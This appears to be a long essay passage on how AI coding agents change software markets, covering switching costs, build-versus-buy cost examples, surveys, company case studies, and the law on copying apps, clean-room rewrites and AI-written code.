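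Salesforce Ben's *Fivetran vs Salesforce Dispute* gives a more suspicious account of Salesforce's motives, describing its stricter enforcement as an attempt to regain control of the data. One executive reportedly said Salesforce had asked their company to pay eight times more for access. Fivetran is the service that had copied Replicated's data out of Salesforce before the move, so limits on such services could make leaving slower and more expensive for the next company.

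HubSpot's chief executive has suggested "toll gates" for agents, according to The Information's *Agent Toll Gates?* (2026). Suppose an assistant did most of the 200-user firm's work in the app, and only 40 people kept accounts. The seller's monthly income from the firm would fall from $20,000 to $4,000, and the seller would need $16,000 a month in tolls to make up the difference.

But the firm could compare that toll with the cost of leaving. Forty accounts on the copy cost $1,600 a month, and a $100,000 move spread over three years adds about $2,800 a month. If the copy's seller gives the assistant free access, the firm would save money by leaving once the incumbent's toll passed about $400 a month. If moving still cost $300,000, the toll could reach about $5,900 a month before leaving saved money. Sellers therefore have a strong incentive to make it hard to take data out of their software.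 Lloyd expects many to do this, but thinks it will protect them only for a while.

Even companies with exclusive data have to work out what to charge, because one hedge fund analyst with agents can make far more queries than before. Moody's bases its price on a customer's expected usage, while FactSet and S&P Global are still deciding, according to Semafor's *Software and data firms rush to meet customers inside the chatbot*.

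### Checks that people have to approve

Agents can move data faster than a company can safely start relying on it. DualEntry, which sells accounting software, says it can transfer a company's full transaction history in 24 hours, compared with 6–12 months for a traditional move. But DualEntry's *ERP Migration* advises customers to close one month's accounts in both the old and new systems so that a senior finance manager can approve the result, so the whole move takes at least a month.

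In the US, a public company that changes its accounting system also changes the financial controls that its auditors examine. According to ClonePartner's *The Ultimate ERP Data Migration Checklist*, the auditors will want records of what data came from the old system, how the company converted it and whether the totals match. An agent can prepare these records, but people at the company are still responsible for them. A new seller's short history is another obstacle. ERP Research, which compares business software, tells buyers who need a long audit track record to weigh the risk of choosing DualEntry, which dates only from 2024.

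Large companies have kept similar checks when using AI to update their own code. In a three-month Google project covering 5,359 files, engineers accepted about 87% of the AI's changes without editing them. *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) reports that human review was the main bottleneck. Bloomberg let its models write more of the code as they improved, but never let them take over checking it. *Hybrid LLM-Deterministic Pipelines for Enterprise-Scale Code Migration at Bloomberg* (2026) explains that a missed error could have harmed hundreds of code collections.

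### Network effects

A migration tool can move a company's old messages but not the people the company writes to. An AI assistant can make it easier to use two networks at once, which *Some Simple Economics of AGI* predicts will remove part of the barrier to leaving. This helps most when both networks are free. In the earlier messaging example, the original app cost $40 a month, so a user who kept it to reach old contacts would save nothing by adding a free copy.

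Agents would hurt the original app more if they could pass messages between its network and the copy's, because the copy could then benefit from the original's users, as *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (2025) points out. But a company that controls access to its app can forbid such connections, as SAP has done with its APIs.

A copier could also fill an empty marketplace with AI agents that act as buyers and sellers. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* warns that such a market may look busy but produce unsafe results, because users can't easily tell which offers to trust.

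### Incumbents have agents too

Established sellers can use AI to improve their own products. Salesforce says AI agents cut one internal migration from 231 days to 13 (The Decoder, *Salesforce claims AI agents cut a 231-day migration to 13 days*). It has since extended coding agents to 15,000 engineers.

New features won't protect an incumbent for long if copiers can rebuild them in weeks, so lower costs may help it more. If AI cut the incumbent's monthly cost per user from $60 to $40, the incumbent could keep the 200-user firm by charging $53 per user. Its profit would be $13 per user, about a third of the $40 it made before the copy appeared.

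Low switching costs also hurt copiers. A firm that has switched once for $100,000 can switch again. A copier that wins the firm at $40 can't later charge more than about $54 if another seller still offers a copy for $40.

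## Will customers write their own software instead of buying it?

A software company can lose customers even if no rival copies its app, because customers can write their own replacements. Some small firms have done this with coding agents, and many larger companies now consider it before buying new software. Few have replaced their main systems this way. Agents have made the first version cheap to build, but maintaining it can still cost more than the subscription did.

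Some of a seller's protections don't work against a customer that writes software only for its own use. It doesn't need a brand, a sales force or a place on other companies' lists of approved suppliers. But it still faces switching costs, and its app has no network of outside users.

### Why firms buy software

A vendor writes an app once and spreads the cost over all its customers. Fivetran, the data-copying service that Replicated used, grew this way. According to Sacra's *Native exports threaten Fivetran*, before such services existed, each company's engineers wrote their own scripts to pull data from the same outside apps and fixed them whenever the apps changed. Conor McCarter, co-founder of the data company Prequel, argues that it makes more sense to write such code "once really well" and sell it to everyone.

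Suppose a firm would have to spend $1.5 million to write an app and $300,000 a year to maintain it. A vendor has to please many kinds of customer, so it might spend ten times as much on both. Split among 500 customers, the vendor's cost comes to $30,000 each to write the app and $6,000 each per year to maintain it.

Geoffrey Litt, a software researcher quoted in Willison (2025), argues that customers buy software instead of writing it because code is expensive. If code became 100 times cheaper, Litt says, "Build-buy tradeoffs often flip." A commercial app's developers have to guess what thousands of strangers need, while a firm that writes its own software can build what it wants and change it later. Litt expects people to own their tools instead of renting the same ones as everyone else.

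### Upkeep decides whether building pays

The 200-user firm from the earlier examples pays $100 per user per month, or $240,000 a year. If it writes its own version, it stops paying the subscription and starts paying for upkeep:

years to pay back = cost of building / (yearly subscription − yearly upkeep)

| Cost of building | Upkeep per year | Saving per year | Time to pay back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
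| $1.5 million | $300,000 | −$60,000 | Never |
| $15,000 | $300,000 | −$60,000 | Never |
| $1.5 million | $100,000 | $140,000 | Almost 11 years |
| $50,000 | $100,000 | $140,000 | About 4 months |
| $50,000 | $250,000 | −$10,000 | Never |

The second row applies Litt's hundredfold fall to the building cost alone, and the firm still loses $60,000 every year. Building never saves money if upkeep costs more than the subscription, however cheap the code is. But when upkeep costs less, cheaper code can make a clearly bad project clearly worthwhile, as the third and fourth rows show.

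At $100 an hour, $100,000 pays for about half of an engineer's time for a year, and $250,000 pays for somewhat more than one full-time engineer. So the choice between building and buying can depend on whether the tool needs an engineer half-time or full-time.

The four-month payback period excludes the cost of moving. If moving adds $100,000, as it did when agents helped the firm switch, the project takes about 13 months to pay for itself.

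The table also leaves out the cost of running a bought app, which can be substantial. If the firm employs an administrator for $100,000 a year to run the app, the total cost of buying rises to $340,000 a year. Even the in-house version with $250,000 of upkeep would then save $90,000 a year, provided it didn't need an administrator too.

### What it cost Fivetran

Fivetran used to pay Atlassian about $65,000 a year for the software behind its status page, which tells customers when Fivetran's service has problems. The price was that high largely because Atlassian charged for each of the 26,000 people who received alerts. Fivetran's *We built our own status page with AI* (2026) describes how two engineers used coding agents to replace the software in about four months.

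| Work | Hours |
| --- | --- |
| Requirements, design and instructions for the agents | 140 |
| Setting up the agents and their tools | 160 |
| Producing a first working version | 162 |
| Making it ready for customers and fixing bugs | 587 |

At Fivetran's assumed rate of $100 an hour, the work cost about $105,000. AI use added at most $4,500, so free AI would have saved only 4% of the total. More than half the hours came after the first version worked, when the engineers had to add real logins, connect the page to Fivetran's other systems, move the subscribers without losing any, and check that the page could send thousands of emails in a few minutes.

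Fivetran expects upkeep to cost $12,400 to $25,000 a year and the project to pay for itself in roughly two and a half years. The higher upkeep figure looks more realistic, because the plan sets aside a tenth of an engineer's time, about 200 hours, which comes to $20,000 at Fivetran's own rate. But the old page also needed at least $10,000 of engineers' time a year, which Fivetran leaves out of the saving. With both changes, the project pays for itself in about 2.2 years. Nobody yet knows what the upkeep will be, because the new page had been live for only about two weeks when Fivetran published these figures.

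Fivetran itself sells software by subscription, and it advises a company with a $10,000 bill to keep buying. Many well-known tools cost a small firm about that much. *Selbst bauen statt lizenzieren* (Cornelißen, 2026) compares Fivetran's costs with October list prices for 50 people. The project tools Monday and Asana and the note-taking app Notion each cost between about 5,000 and 15,000 euros or dollars a year, depending on the plan. Cornelißen also cites the German podcaster Philipp Klöckner, who thinks a firm can now build something like Monday for less than Monday's maker spent, but not for less than a licence costs.

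*What you can't vibe code* (Brikman, 2026) describes a start-up whose head of software testing, who wasn't a developer, built a replacement for the project tracker Jira. In March 2026, someone with a relative at the company called it far better than Jira. By July the staff had switched to Linear, a commercial tracker, because maintaining their own was taking time from their real work. At Cornelißen's prices, Asana's cheaper plan costs a 50-person firm $6,594 a year. If staff time is worth $100 an hour, a home-made tracker costs more than that once it needs about 66 hours of work a year, or a little over an hour a week.

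### How many companies are doing this?

The most useful survey is the consultancy McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), which 1,719 people answered in May and June. Among those whose organisations regularly use AI, 32% said their organisation had skipped one or more purchases of software, whether a whole product or a single feature, because coding agents let it make its own version. The share was 41% in technology, 19% in insurance and 17% in the public and social sector, though the insurance figure is based on only 40 people.

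A company counts towards the 32% if it skipped buying just one feature, and the question was about new purchases, not cancelled contracts. So a company in the 32% could still be spending more on software than it did last year.

In a survey by Retool, which sells a tool for building internal apps, 35% of 817 respondents said their teams had replaced functions of at least one SaaS tool with something they had built (McKeon, *The build vs. buy shift*). But the respondents were people who build software, including Retool's own customers, so the share among ordinary companies is probably lower. Tropic, which helps companies buy software, later cited the figure without this context, giving 35% as the share of "enterprises" that have replaced a tool.

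The accounting and consulting firm EY surveyed 534 senior leaders in the US in April and May. According to EY's *C-Suites Pivot from AI Adoption to Unlocking Value* (2026), 87% of those whose organisations invest in AI had deployed or were piloting programmes to build software for internal use. That figure includes small trials as well as finished systems. 72% said problems with such software were slowing progress, though EY sells advice on managing those problems.

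Companies' preference for building software over buying it doesn't seem to have changed much. The Futurum Group's *Enterprises Maintain 56% Build-In-House Preference Despite SaaS Strengths* (2026) reports that 56.0% of 830 IT decision-makers preferred to build most of their applications, compared with 56.6% half a year earlier. If coding agents were already leading many companies to switch from buying to building, this share should have risen.

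Interviews and spending records suggest that companies are keeping the tools they have but buying fewer new ones. YipitData's *How AI Is Reshaping Software Budgets in 2026* quotes a manager who now wants to see whether AI can solve a problem before signing a multi-year contract. *The death of SaaS has been greatly exaggerated*, by Ramp's lead economist, Kharazian, uses Ramp's payments data and finds that buyers' behaviour doesn't yet support the claim that SaaS is dying. A seller whose customers all stay but buy nothing more stops growing, and it can't find the reason by counting lost customers.

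### Small firms that left Salesforce

In July 2026, The Information's *How Small Firms Use Claude to Quit Salesforce* described several companies that had replaced their customer databases. A Chinese summary by 李, *美国小企业掀起Salesforce“退订潮”，用AI自建软件大幅压缩成本*, reports that at least five firms with 20 to 70 employees had left Salesforce or HubSpot within six months.

| Firm | Employees | Salesforce contract, per year | Expected running cost of its own app, per year |
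| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hank AI, medical software | 24 | $40,000 | $500 |
| Atonom, a start-up | 45 | $40,000 | $1,200 |

These running costs almost certainly exclude people's time, since $500 would pay for only five hours of an engineer's work at Fivetran's rate. If Hank AI's app needed four hours of attention a week, upkeep would be closer to $21,000 a year. The firm would still save about $19,000, but the app would be much less of a bargain than it appears in the table.

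The Seattle Seawolves, a rugby team, cut their software spending by about $100,000 after four engineers spent four months replacing Salesforce and a ticketing system. If the engineers worked on it full-time at $4,000 a week each, the project cost over $270,000 and will take almost three years to pay for itself.

Greenleaf Management, a property company with about 55 employees, has a stronger case for writing its own software. It says it saves about $100,000 a year by replacing Salesforce with its own app, which costs about $300 a month to run. It had been paying a full-time employee and an outside consultant to look after Salesforce, although one of its partners says in EMARKETER's *Custom AI-coded apps help small firms trim SaaS expenses* that it was "only using a little piece of it". Greenleaf only had to copy the part it used, and a small program needs less upkeep.

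Some companies that replace a software product with their own app then pay another vendor for the platform they build it on. Harmonic, which runs a database of start-ups, replaced a $20,000-a-year product with an app it built in Retool, where it now runs 33 internal apps. Harmonic still depends on a software vendor, although McKeon presents the change as a move from buying to building.

### What Klarna did

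The best-known example is Klarna, a Swedish payments company that said in 2024 it was dropping Salesforce and Workday, which sells personnel software. According to the company's account in *Klarna Didn't Replace Salesforce & Workday with AI* (Mitchell, 2024), it moved its personnel work to Deel, another SaaS product, and replaced Salesforce with a mixture of bought tools and its own software. Many people had instead concluded that AI had replaced both products.

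AI may not have prompted the decision either. OnlyCFO, in *Build vs Buy*, cites a 2022 transcript from Freshworks, a Salesforce rival, as a sign that Klarna had begun leaving Salesforce two years earlier. Klarna had also been using Deel for payroll for some time. Klarna was preparing to go public, so it benefited from looking like a leader in AI.

Klarna built an internal assistant, Kiki, that answers employees' questions from information that used to be stored in separate systems. Neo4j's *At Klarna, we’re transforming the way we collaborate* reports that 85% of employees use Kiki and that Klarna has retired more than 1,200 SaaS systems. Neo4j supplies the database behind Kiki, so it has a reason to advertise the project. Klarna could also have retired many of those systems because few people used them. Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, doesn't expect other companies to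 follow, according to ITPro's *No, I don't think it is the end of Salesforce*.

Bersin, who analyses personnel software, was sceptical from the start in *Klarna Claims AI Will Replace Workday*. He says many much bigger companies had tried to build such systems and then gone back to vendors. They did so before today's coding agents existed, so their experience is a better guide to how hard such systems are to maintain than to how much the code costs to write.

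### Internal tools and systems of record

Companies mostly replace small tools. YipitData's *Who's Winning and Losing as Anthropic Scales?* found that companies most consistently replaced internal tools and workflows, not large platforms. Companies that spend heavily on Anthropic's models were also unusually likely to drop narrow products such as Polly, a polling tool. These companies may differ from others in more than their spending, so this doesn't prove that Claude replaced those products. The research firm IDC (2026) sees a gradual move towards building software instead of buying it where customers' needs vary widely and the legal requirements are simple.

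If a report generator fails for a day, the firm can run it again without much harm. A system of record holds the only authoritative copy of a company's accounts or customer list, so an error there may spread into invoices and tax returns before anyone notices. Brikman argues that software that stores data, handles money or provides security becomes reliable only after years of real use have exposed its faults.

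The company's size matters as well as the type of software. Greenleaf's customer list is a system of record, but 55 people can check it and correct mistakes. The travel company Engine has about 1,000 employees and has used Salesforce for almost ten years. One of its executives estimates that switching would take at least a year, and the company has no plans to switch.

Sanofi, a drug company with about 75,000 employees, is building AI agents for jobs such as handling reports of faulty equipment. It aims to give them 80% of the work that ServiceNow, other software and outside contractors now do, and hopes to save at least $10 million a year. Its chief digital officer admits there is considerable resistance among the staff, and the new arrangement still relies on software from two other vendors.

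Curative, a health insurer in Texas, went further and cancelled a Salesforce contract worth $600,000 a year after building a replacement in two months, according to Activant Capital's *So You Vibecoded Salesforce. Now What?* (2026). The same money would pay for three full-time engineers at $100 an hour, so Curative can afford much more upkeep than Hank AI can. Companies are therefore most tempted to replace their most expensive software, though errors in those systems are usually the most dangerous.

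### Who answers for a home-made tool?

A company that makes its own app has no vendor obliged to fix it when it fails, so the job goes to whoever made it, if that person still works there. An analyst at the research firm Forrester describes "accidental developers", who ask an AI for an answer and get a program they didn't intend to write. They rarely review the code, and those who do often can't understand it.

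Employers may not know about the programs their employees write. In McKeon's survey, 60% of builders had made something outside the IT department's oversight in the past year. If one of them leaves, colleagues may discover that the monthly sales report depends on a program running on that person's laptop. A coding agent could help a successor understand the program, but only if the successor can find it.

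The work of maintaining small tools also adds up. SaaStr, which runs events for software companies, built a portal for sponsors in days to replace a $10,000-a-year product. It now maintains more than ten such apps and over twenty AI agents. SaaStr's *The Rise of the n=1 App* says they are worth the trouble, but warns that SaaStr now has to fix every problem itself, even one as small as a sponsor being unable to upload a picture.

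For regulated companies, much of the burden is legal. Curative's customer database contains members' health records, so Curative must produce a reliable record of who did what and is liable if the data leaks. Activant Capital, an investment firm, argues that such companies buy software partly so that another company is formally accountable. INSEAD Knowledge's *Will AI Eat SaaS' Lunch* predicts that the costs of certifying home-made systems and insuring against their failures will use up much of what companies save by building them.

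Activant had expected regulated companies to be among the last to build their own systems. It now asks whether regulation protected vendors mainly because compliant software was expensive to write. Curative's first serious audit should provide some evidence on that question.

Salesforce is using its reputation to sell to customers who want to build their own software. In August 2026 it announced a partnership with Anthropic that lets companies use Claude on their Salesforce data within Salesforce's security controls. A health insurer, for example, can build its own tools without certifying everything itself, but it remains a Salesforce customer.

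### Threatening to build

A customer can benefit from being able to build even if it never does. Suppose the 200-user firm could build a replacement for $50,000, move to it for $100,000 and maintain it for $100,000 a year. Over three years, the highest subscription it should accept is:

upkeep + (building + moving) / 3 = $100,000 + $50,000 = $150,000 a year

That is $62.50 per user per month, compared with the $100 the firm pays now. If serving each user costs the seller $60, its monthly profit per user falls from $40 to $2.50. The $40 copy in the last section gave the firm a slightly stronger position, with a limit of about $54, but only if someone was selling a copy. If upkeep were $250,000, the limit would be $300,000 a year, and the seller could safely ignore the threat.

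Sellers have good reason to make concessions when a customer might really leave. Sacra's *Buyer Leverage in SaaS Renewals* points out that losing a customer also means losing its future subscriptions, so even a seller that dislikes discounts may prefer to grant one. According to 李, some large companies are already asking traditional software vendors for shorter contracts or better terms while spending more on AI.

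A working prototype makes the threat more believable, but it costs money to build. Fivetran's first version took 462 hours including preparation, or about $46,000 at its rate. A firm that built one only to bargain would have to win 10% off a $240,000 subscription for two years to recover the money. An experienced seller knows that most of the work comes after the prototype. Salesforce's president told investors in late 2025 that business customers had all tried building for themselves and found they couldn't make the results reliable and secure enough.

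Vendors are also trying to strengthen their position before renewal talks start. Forrester's *2026 H1 Enterprise Software Earnings Reveal A New Vendor Power Play* argues that they are changing the terms while customers are still installing their products. A company that signs up for a vendor's AI agents this year and reorganises its work around them will find it harder to threaten to leave when the contract ends.

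## Does the law prevent copying an app with AI?

A copier who writes new code, working only from what an app visibly does, usually doesn't infringe the seller's copyright. Copyright covers a program's code and some of its text and artwork, but not its functions. Patents can cover functions, though many software ideas can't be patented. Sellers have stronger claims against copiers who used leaked code, broke a contract or imitated the look of the app's screens.

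### What each right covers

| Right | What it covers | Does it stop someone rebuilding the functions in new code? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copyright | Code, and original text, artwork and screen design | No |
| Patent | A specific invention | Yes, even if the copier never saw the original |
| Trade secret | Valuable information that its owner keeps confidential | Only if the copier got the information improperly |
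| Trade dress | A look that buyers associate with one seller | No, but the copy has to look different |
| Contract | Whatever the customer agreed to | Sometimes, but it binds only those who agreed |

US copyright law doesn't protect any "idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation". Someone copying Slack can therefore build an app where people post messages in channels, but can't reuse Slack's source code, icons or help pages. Ideas are harder to separate from their expression inside a program, and courts have been working out how to do it for more than thirty years.

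### Four rulings on copied software

In *Computer Associates International, Inc. v. Altai, Inc.* (1992), the Second Circuit held that Altai's rewrite of a program containing a rival's code did not infringe copyright. A programmer had left Computer Associates for Altai and taken source code along, and about 30% of a new Altai program came from that code. Altai rewrote the program after Computer Associates sued, and eventually paid $364,444 for the infringing version. Before comparing the rewrite with the original, the judges set aside ideas, parts that efficiency or other software dictated, and anything in the public domain. They found very little similarity in what remained. In the amended opinion, which OpenCasebook reproduces, they concede that copyright may be a "relatively weak barrier" to reaching the ideas behind a program's code.

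Borland copied the 469 menu commands of the spreadsheet Lotus 1-2-3, but none of its code, so that Lotus users could switch without learning new commands or rewriting their macros. The First Circuit held in *Lotus Development Corporation v. Borland International, Inc.* (1995) that the menu was a "method of operation", which nobody can copyright. It did not rule on the look of Lotus's screens. The Supreme Court reviewed the case in 1996 but split evenly, according to a later opinion reproduced by Occidental College, so Borland's victory stood, but other US courts don't have to follow the ruling.

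Google wrote millions of lines of new code for Android, its phone system. It also copied about 11,500 lines from Java, a programming platform now owned by Oracle, so that programmers could use commands they already knew. In *Google LLC v. Oracle America, Inc.* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that this copying was fair use, a US exception to copyright that permits some copying without the owner's consent. The court assumed that copyright covered the lines but did not decide whether it does.

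The European ruling is the closest to what coding agents do. SAS Institute had spent 35 years developing its statistics software, and customers had written many programs in its own language. Without seeing the source code, World Programming built a replacement that could run those programs, aiming to give the same output for the same input. In *SAS Institute Inc. v World Programming Ltd* (2012), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a program's functions, programming language and file formats are not part of the expression that software copyright protects. It also held that a lawful user may study how a program behaves, and that a licence can't take this right away.

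The judges left SAS some protection. A copier can still infringe by reproducing the original wording of a manual, which is a risk for anyone who gives an AI agent the seller's help pages. The judges also left open whether a language or file format could get ordinary copyright as a creative work.

The Lotus and SAS rulings make it easier to copy an app's features and take its customers. Customers who switch to a rival need less retraining if it uses familiar commands, and have fewer records to convert if it can read their existing files. But the European right to study a program belongs to people entitled to use a copy of it. It is less clear that the right applies to SaaS customers, who may never receive a copy because most of the program stays on the seller's servers.

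### Patents

A patent covers an invention, not the words that describe it, so its owner can stop even someone who developed the same thing independently. In *When Code Writes Itself*, Tsang, Patel and Hayes expect patents to matter more to software companies as AI makes it easy to write the same feature in different code. All three work at a law firm that advises technology companies.

The main obstacle to patenting software in the US is *Alice v. CLS Bank*, a 2014 Supreme Court decision. Alice had patented a way for a computer to act as a go-between in a financial deal, so that neither side had to trust the other to pay. The Court held that using a go-between was an abstract idea, and that carrying it out on an ordinary computer did not make it patentable. Courts now ask whether a patent is about an abstract idea and, if so, whether it adds something inventive. Under this test, a patent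 on sorting office messages into channels would probably fail, while one on a new method of compressing video might survive.

Software companies still use patents against rivals. Law360's *Eve Legal Accused By AI.Law Of Infringing AI Drafting Tech* reports a 2026 lawsuit over a patent on using AI to generate legal documents. But patents are expensive to get, and they expire 20 years after the application, so a copier can freely use methods from the 1990s.

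### The look of an app

US trade dress law protects a product's appearance if buyers associate it with one seller. It doesn't cover features that make the product work better, such as putting the Send button next to the message box.

In 2012 a federal court in New Jersey ruled against a phone game that closely copied the blocks and playing field of Tetris. The game's maker was free to use the rules of Tetris, but copying its look infringed both copyright and trade dress. A company that copied Threes would have been safer designing its own tiles and artwork, as the maker of 2048 largely did.

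An agent that rebuilds an app from its screens may copy more of the look than it needs to. Papermark, which makes open-source software for sharing confidential documents, has accused the insurance start-up Corgi of reproducing its features, workflow and interface wording. Corgi says it used none of Papermark's code, according to Open Source For You's *Corgi Denies Copying Code In Open Source Dispute*. Even if that is true, the complaint about wording remains, because copyright can cover original text on a screen. Someone copying an app can easily reduce this risk by telling the agent to write new text and design a different layout.

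### Secrets and contracts

Trade secret law protects only information that is secret. Tsang and colleagues explain that a trade secret's owner has no claim against someone who works out the same information independently or by examining a product. So a company can use trade secret law to protect its source code, but not a feature that every customer can see.

Legal claims against a copier are stronger when the copier had inside access. In July 2026 Runlayer, a start-up whose product controls AI agents' access to company data, sued Rippling, which sells personnel software. The Next Web's *Runlayer showed Rippling its source code* reports that Rippling tried the product for nearly a year and received its source code and development plans. Rippling had signed a confidentiality agreement and a trial contract that barred copying. After talks broke down over price, a Rippling insider allegedly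 told Runlayer that Rippling had built "almost a 1 to 1 copy". Rippling denies taking anything and says it used only its own information.

Runlayer's claims depend on what Rippling learned and what it had promised, not on whether AI wrote Rippling's product. Another suit accuses an AI start-up's founder of posing as a licensed appraiser to get into a rival's software (Kostro, 2026, *AI Co. Founder Copied Real Estate Appraisal Tool, Suit Says*).

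Many SaaS contracts forbid customers to use the product to build a competitor. An agent that explores an app on screen usually needs an account, and whoever opens the account has to accept those terms. SAS also sued World Programming in the US, where a judge ruled that World Programming had broken the licence and a jury found that it had obtained the licence by fraud. In 2017 an appeals court upheld an award of about $79 million. The European court, however, had held that a licence couldn't forbid the same kind of study of how a program works.

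Contracts have gaps too. They don't bind a copier who never signed up and learned about the app from public videos. Older contracts may also be unclear about AI. Proskauer's *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight* (2025) describes a dispute between two legal research companies, Fastcase and Alexi, over whether a licence for "internal research purposes" allowed Alexi to train AI on Fastcase's data. They signed the licence before generative AI was widely known.

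### How a clean room works

A clean-room rebuild is a way to create evidence that nobody copied the original code. Gregg and Koustenis (2026), in *512,000 Lines, One Night, Zero Permission*, trace its use to 1984, when Phoenix Technologies cloned the BIOS of IBM's personal computer, the built-in program that starts the machine. A typical clean room works like this:

1. One team studies the original and writes a specification of what it does.
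2. A lawyer or another reviewer removes anything that comes from the original's code and isn't needed to describe its behaviour.
3. A separate team, whose members have never seen the original code, writes a new program from the specification.
4. The two teams communicate only through the reviewer, and everyone keeps dated records.

An owner who sues for copyright infringement has to prove that the defendant copied the work and that the result is substantially similar to the parts copyright protects. A good clean room makes both harder to prove, though it isn't a special defence in copyright law.

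Altai used a simpler version. It excluded the programmer who had taken the code, locked the code away and assigned eight people who hadn't worked on the earlier program to rewrite it. They finished in about six months. At $4,000 a week per person, the rewrite would cost about $832,000 today. The programmer Willison says AI agents can do a version of this work in hours.

Altai may not have needed the clean room to win its case. The judges assumed that Altai had access to the original code while rewriting the program, and still ruled in its favour because the two programs had so little protected material in common.

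### The chardet dispute

Chardet is a free library that detects which character encoding a text uses, so that accented letters don't turn into gibberish. Mark Pilgrim released it in 2006 under the LGPL, a "copyleft" licence. Anyone may use and change the code, but anyone who distributes a modified version must keep it under the same licence. Dan Blanchard has maintained chardet since 2012 and wanted it in Python's standard library, which doesn't accept LGPL code.

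In March 2026 Blanchard released version 7.0.0, a complete rewrite made with Claude, under the much looser MIT licence. Two days later Pilgrim objected that Blanchard had no right to change the licence. *The relicensing of chardet* (Corbet, 2026) sets out both arguments. Pilgrim said it wasn't a clean-room rewrite, because Blanchard had known the old code for years. Blanchard replied that a clean room is only a means of producing independent code, and that the new code was independent. A similarity checker had found at most a 1.29% match with the previous release.

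Blanchard had started with an empty folder and told Claude not to base anything on the old code. But Claude did look at some of the old source, as Willison noticed, and its training data almost certainly included every earlier version.

Open-source lawyers have mostly sided with Blanchard on copyright. Richard Fontana, who helped write the current LGPL, saw no basis for requiring the new version to use that licence, because nobody had identified protected material from the old version in it (quoted in Willison, 2026). Meeker, in *The Chardet Controversy*, thinks this analysis is probably right. ShiftMag's *License Laundering and the Death of Clean Room* argues that Blanchard's mistake was to call the code independent while releasing it as the next version of chardet.

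Fontana's view fits the Altai ruling, in which the rewritten code mattered more than who had seen the original. Pilgrim could still test that view in court, but Corbet expected a lawsuit to be expensive and its outcome uncertain.

### Can a model be a clean room if it has read the original?

Altai kept the programmer who knew the original code away from the rewrite. By that standard, a model trained on the original code shouldn't write the new version either. It may reproduce a protected passage from its training data without the user noticing. Meeker is more optimistic and suggests that AI can serve as a neutral go-between for the people who write the specification and those who write the new program.

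A clean room is meant to prove that whoever wrote the new code never had access to the original, which is impossible if the writer is a model that has read it. The copier can still win by showing that the new code contains nothing protected, but a low similarity score is weak evidence of independence. In *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting*, Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues (2026) asked three agents to rewrite six copyleft projects from scratch, three times each, and deliberately left the original code available to them.

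Of the 54 rewrites, 42 scored below 25% similarity to the original and six scored below 5%. Chance had a large effect on the scores. Rewrites of the same project differed by as much as 75 percentage points. In 7 of the 18 combinations of project and agent, the three runs with identical instructions fell on both sides of the 25% line. A copier could therefore run an agent several times and show a court only the lowest score.

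It is also hard for an owner to prove that code is a disguised copy. The researchers looked for other traces of the originals, such as distinctive text and the outside libraries they used. The rewrites shared many of these, but so did programs people had written independently for the same task.

*Launder-Bench* (Hu, Pu and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem with a process closer to a clean room. An agent wrote specifications and tests from a program's source code, then rebuilt the program from the specifications without access to the code. The researchers then tried to detect which programs shared an origin. Given one related pair of programs and one unrelated pair, their best general detector would score the related pair higher about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

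Besides examining the finished code, courts can order a copier to hand over the instructions it gave the AI agent and the record of which files the agent opened. Those records could help or hurt the copier's case, depending on whether it acted honestly.

The training problem mostly concerns open-source software. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) argues that a licence requiring people to share their changes stops being effective when they can cheaply rewrite the program instead. Slack and Photoshop are closed-source, so their code should not be in a model's training data unless it has leaked. Someone who copies a closed-source app without seeing its code is in much the same position as World Programming, and probably has a better copyright defence than Blanchard.

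### When source code leaks

On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the 512,000 lines of source code behind Claude Code, its coding tool. Others quickly posted copies. Anthropic sent 8,100 takedown notices about direct copies, according to *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*. But within hours a developer had used a competing AI system to rewrite the program in Python, and that version stayed online.

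The developer called it a clean-room rewrite, although the agent had worked directly from the leaked code. Gregg and Koustenis point out that rewriting code in another programming language doesn't automatically avoid infringement, because US courts also compare a program's structure and organisation. Feeding someone's confidential code into an AI tool may also break trade secret law or a contract, whatever the tool produces.

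Anthropic hadn't sued over the rewrite by early April. By then, no court had ruled on whether an AI rewrite can count as a clean-room rewrite, or whether giving an agent the original code makes the result a derivative work, which needs the owner's permission.

### Who owns code that AI wrote?

The copier may have trouble protecting the copy. In January 2025 the US Copyright Office confirmed that work generated mainly by AI, without meaningful human authorship, doesn't qualify for copyright. In March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, in which lower courts had refused copyright for a picture with no human author.

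Suppose a company tells an agent to copy an invoicing app and publishes the result without changing it. A second company could probably take that code, put its own name on it and sell it. The first company would have a better claim if its programmers had written or substantially rearranged parts of the code, but only to what they contributed. Tsang and colleagues therefore say that software companies may now need people to write more of their code if they want copyright in it.

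Blanchard faced a version of this question and later replaced the MIT licence with an even looser one that doesn't require users to keep a copyright notice.

Copyright may also cover less of an established seller's code as AI agents write more of it. Anthropic's lead engineer on Claude Code had said publicly that AI wrote all of their recent contributions. Gregg and Koustenis think this could make it harder for Anthropic to enforce its copyright in the leaked program.

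The lack of copyright in AI-written code matters less for SaaS, because customers never see most of the code and the seller can keep it as a trade secret, which doesn't require a human author. The lack of copyright matters more for downloaded apps and open-source projects, since anyone who gets the code can copy it word for word.

### What the law can delay

Lawsuits are slow compared with coding agents. Lotus sued in July 1990, and the case ended in 1996. Oracle's case against Google took more than ten years. Someone who copies an app can release many new versions in that time, unless a court orders them to stop.

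Such an order can hurt a copier even when the copying is lawful. Before Borland won its appeal, an injunction barred it from using the Lotus menus, and it faced a $300 million claim that could have put it out of business, according to Brown's *Copyright Ruling Against Borland Overturned*. A small start-up might give up on a lawful copy because it can't afford to defend it in court. Large customers may also refuse to buy from a company that could lose a lawsuit.

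Legal risk adds to the cost of entry. In the earlier model, 23 copiers entered at a cost of $0.6 million each, which lowered the price from $50 to $4. If each copier also faced a one-in-five chance of a lawsuit that cost it $3 million, the expected cost of entry would double to $1.2 million, but 16 copiers would still enter and the price would rise only to about $5.56. To keep every copier out, the expected legal cost would have to exceed about $44 million per copier.

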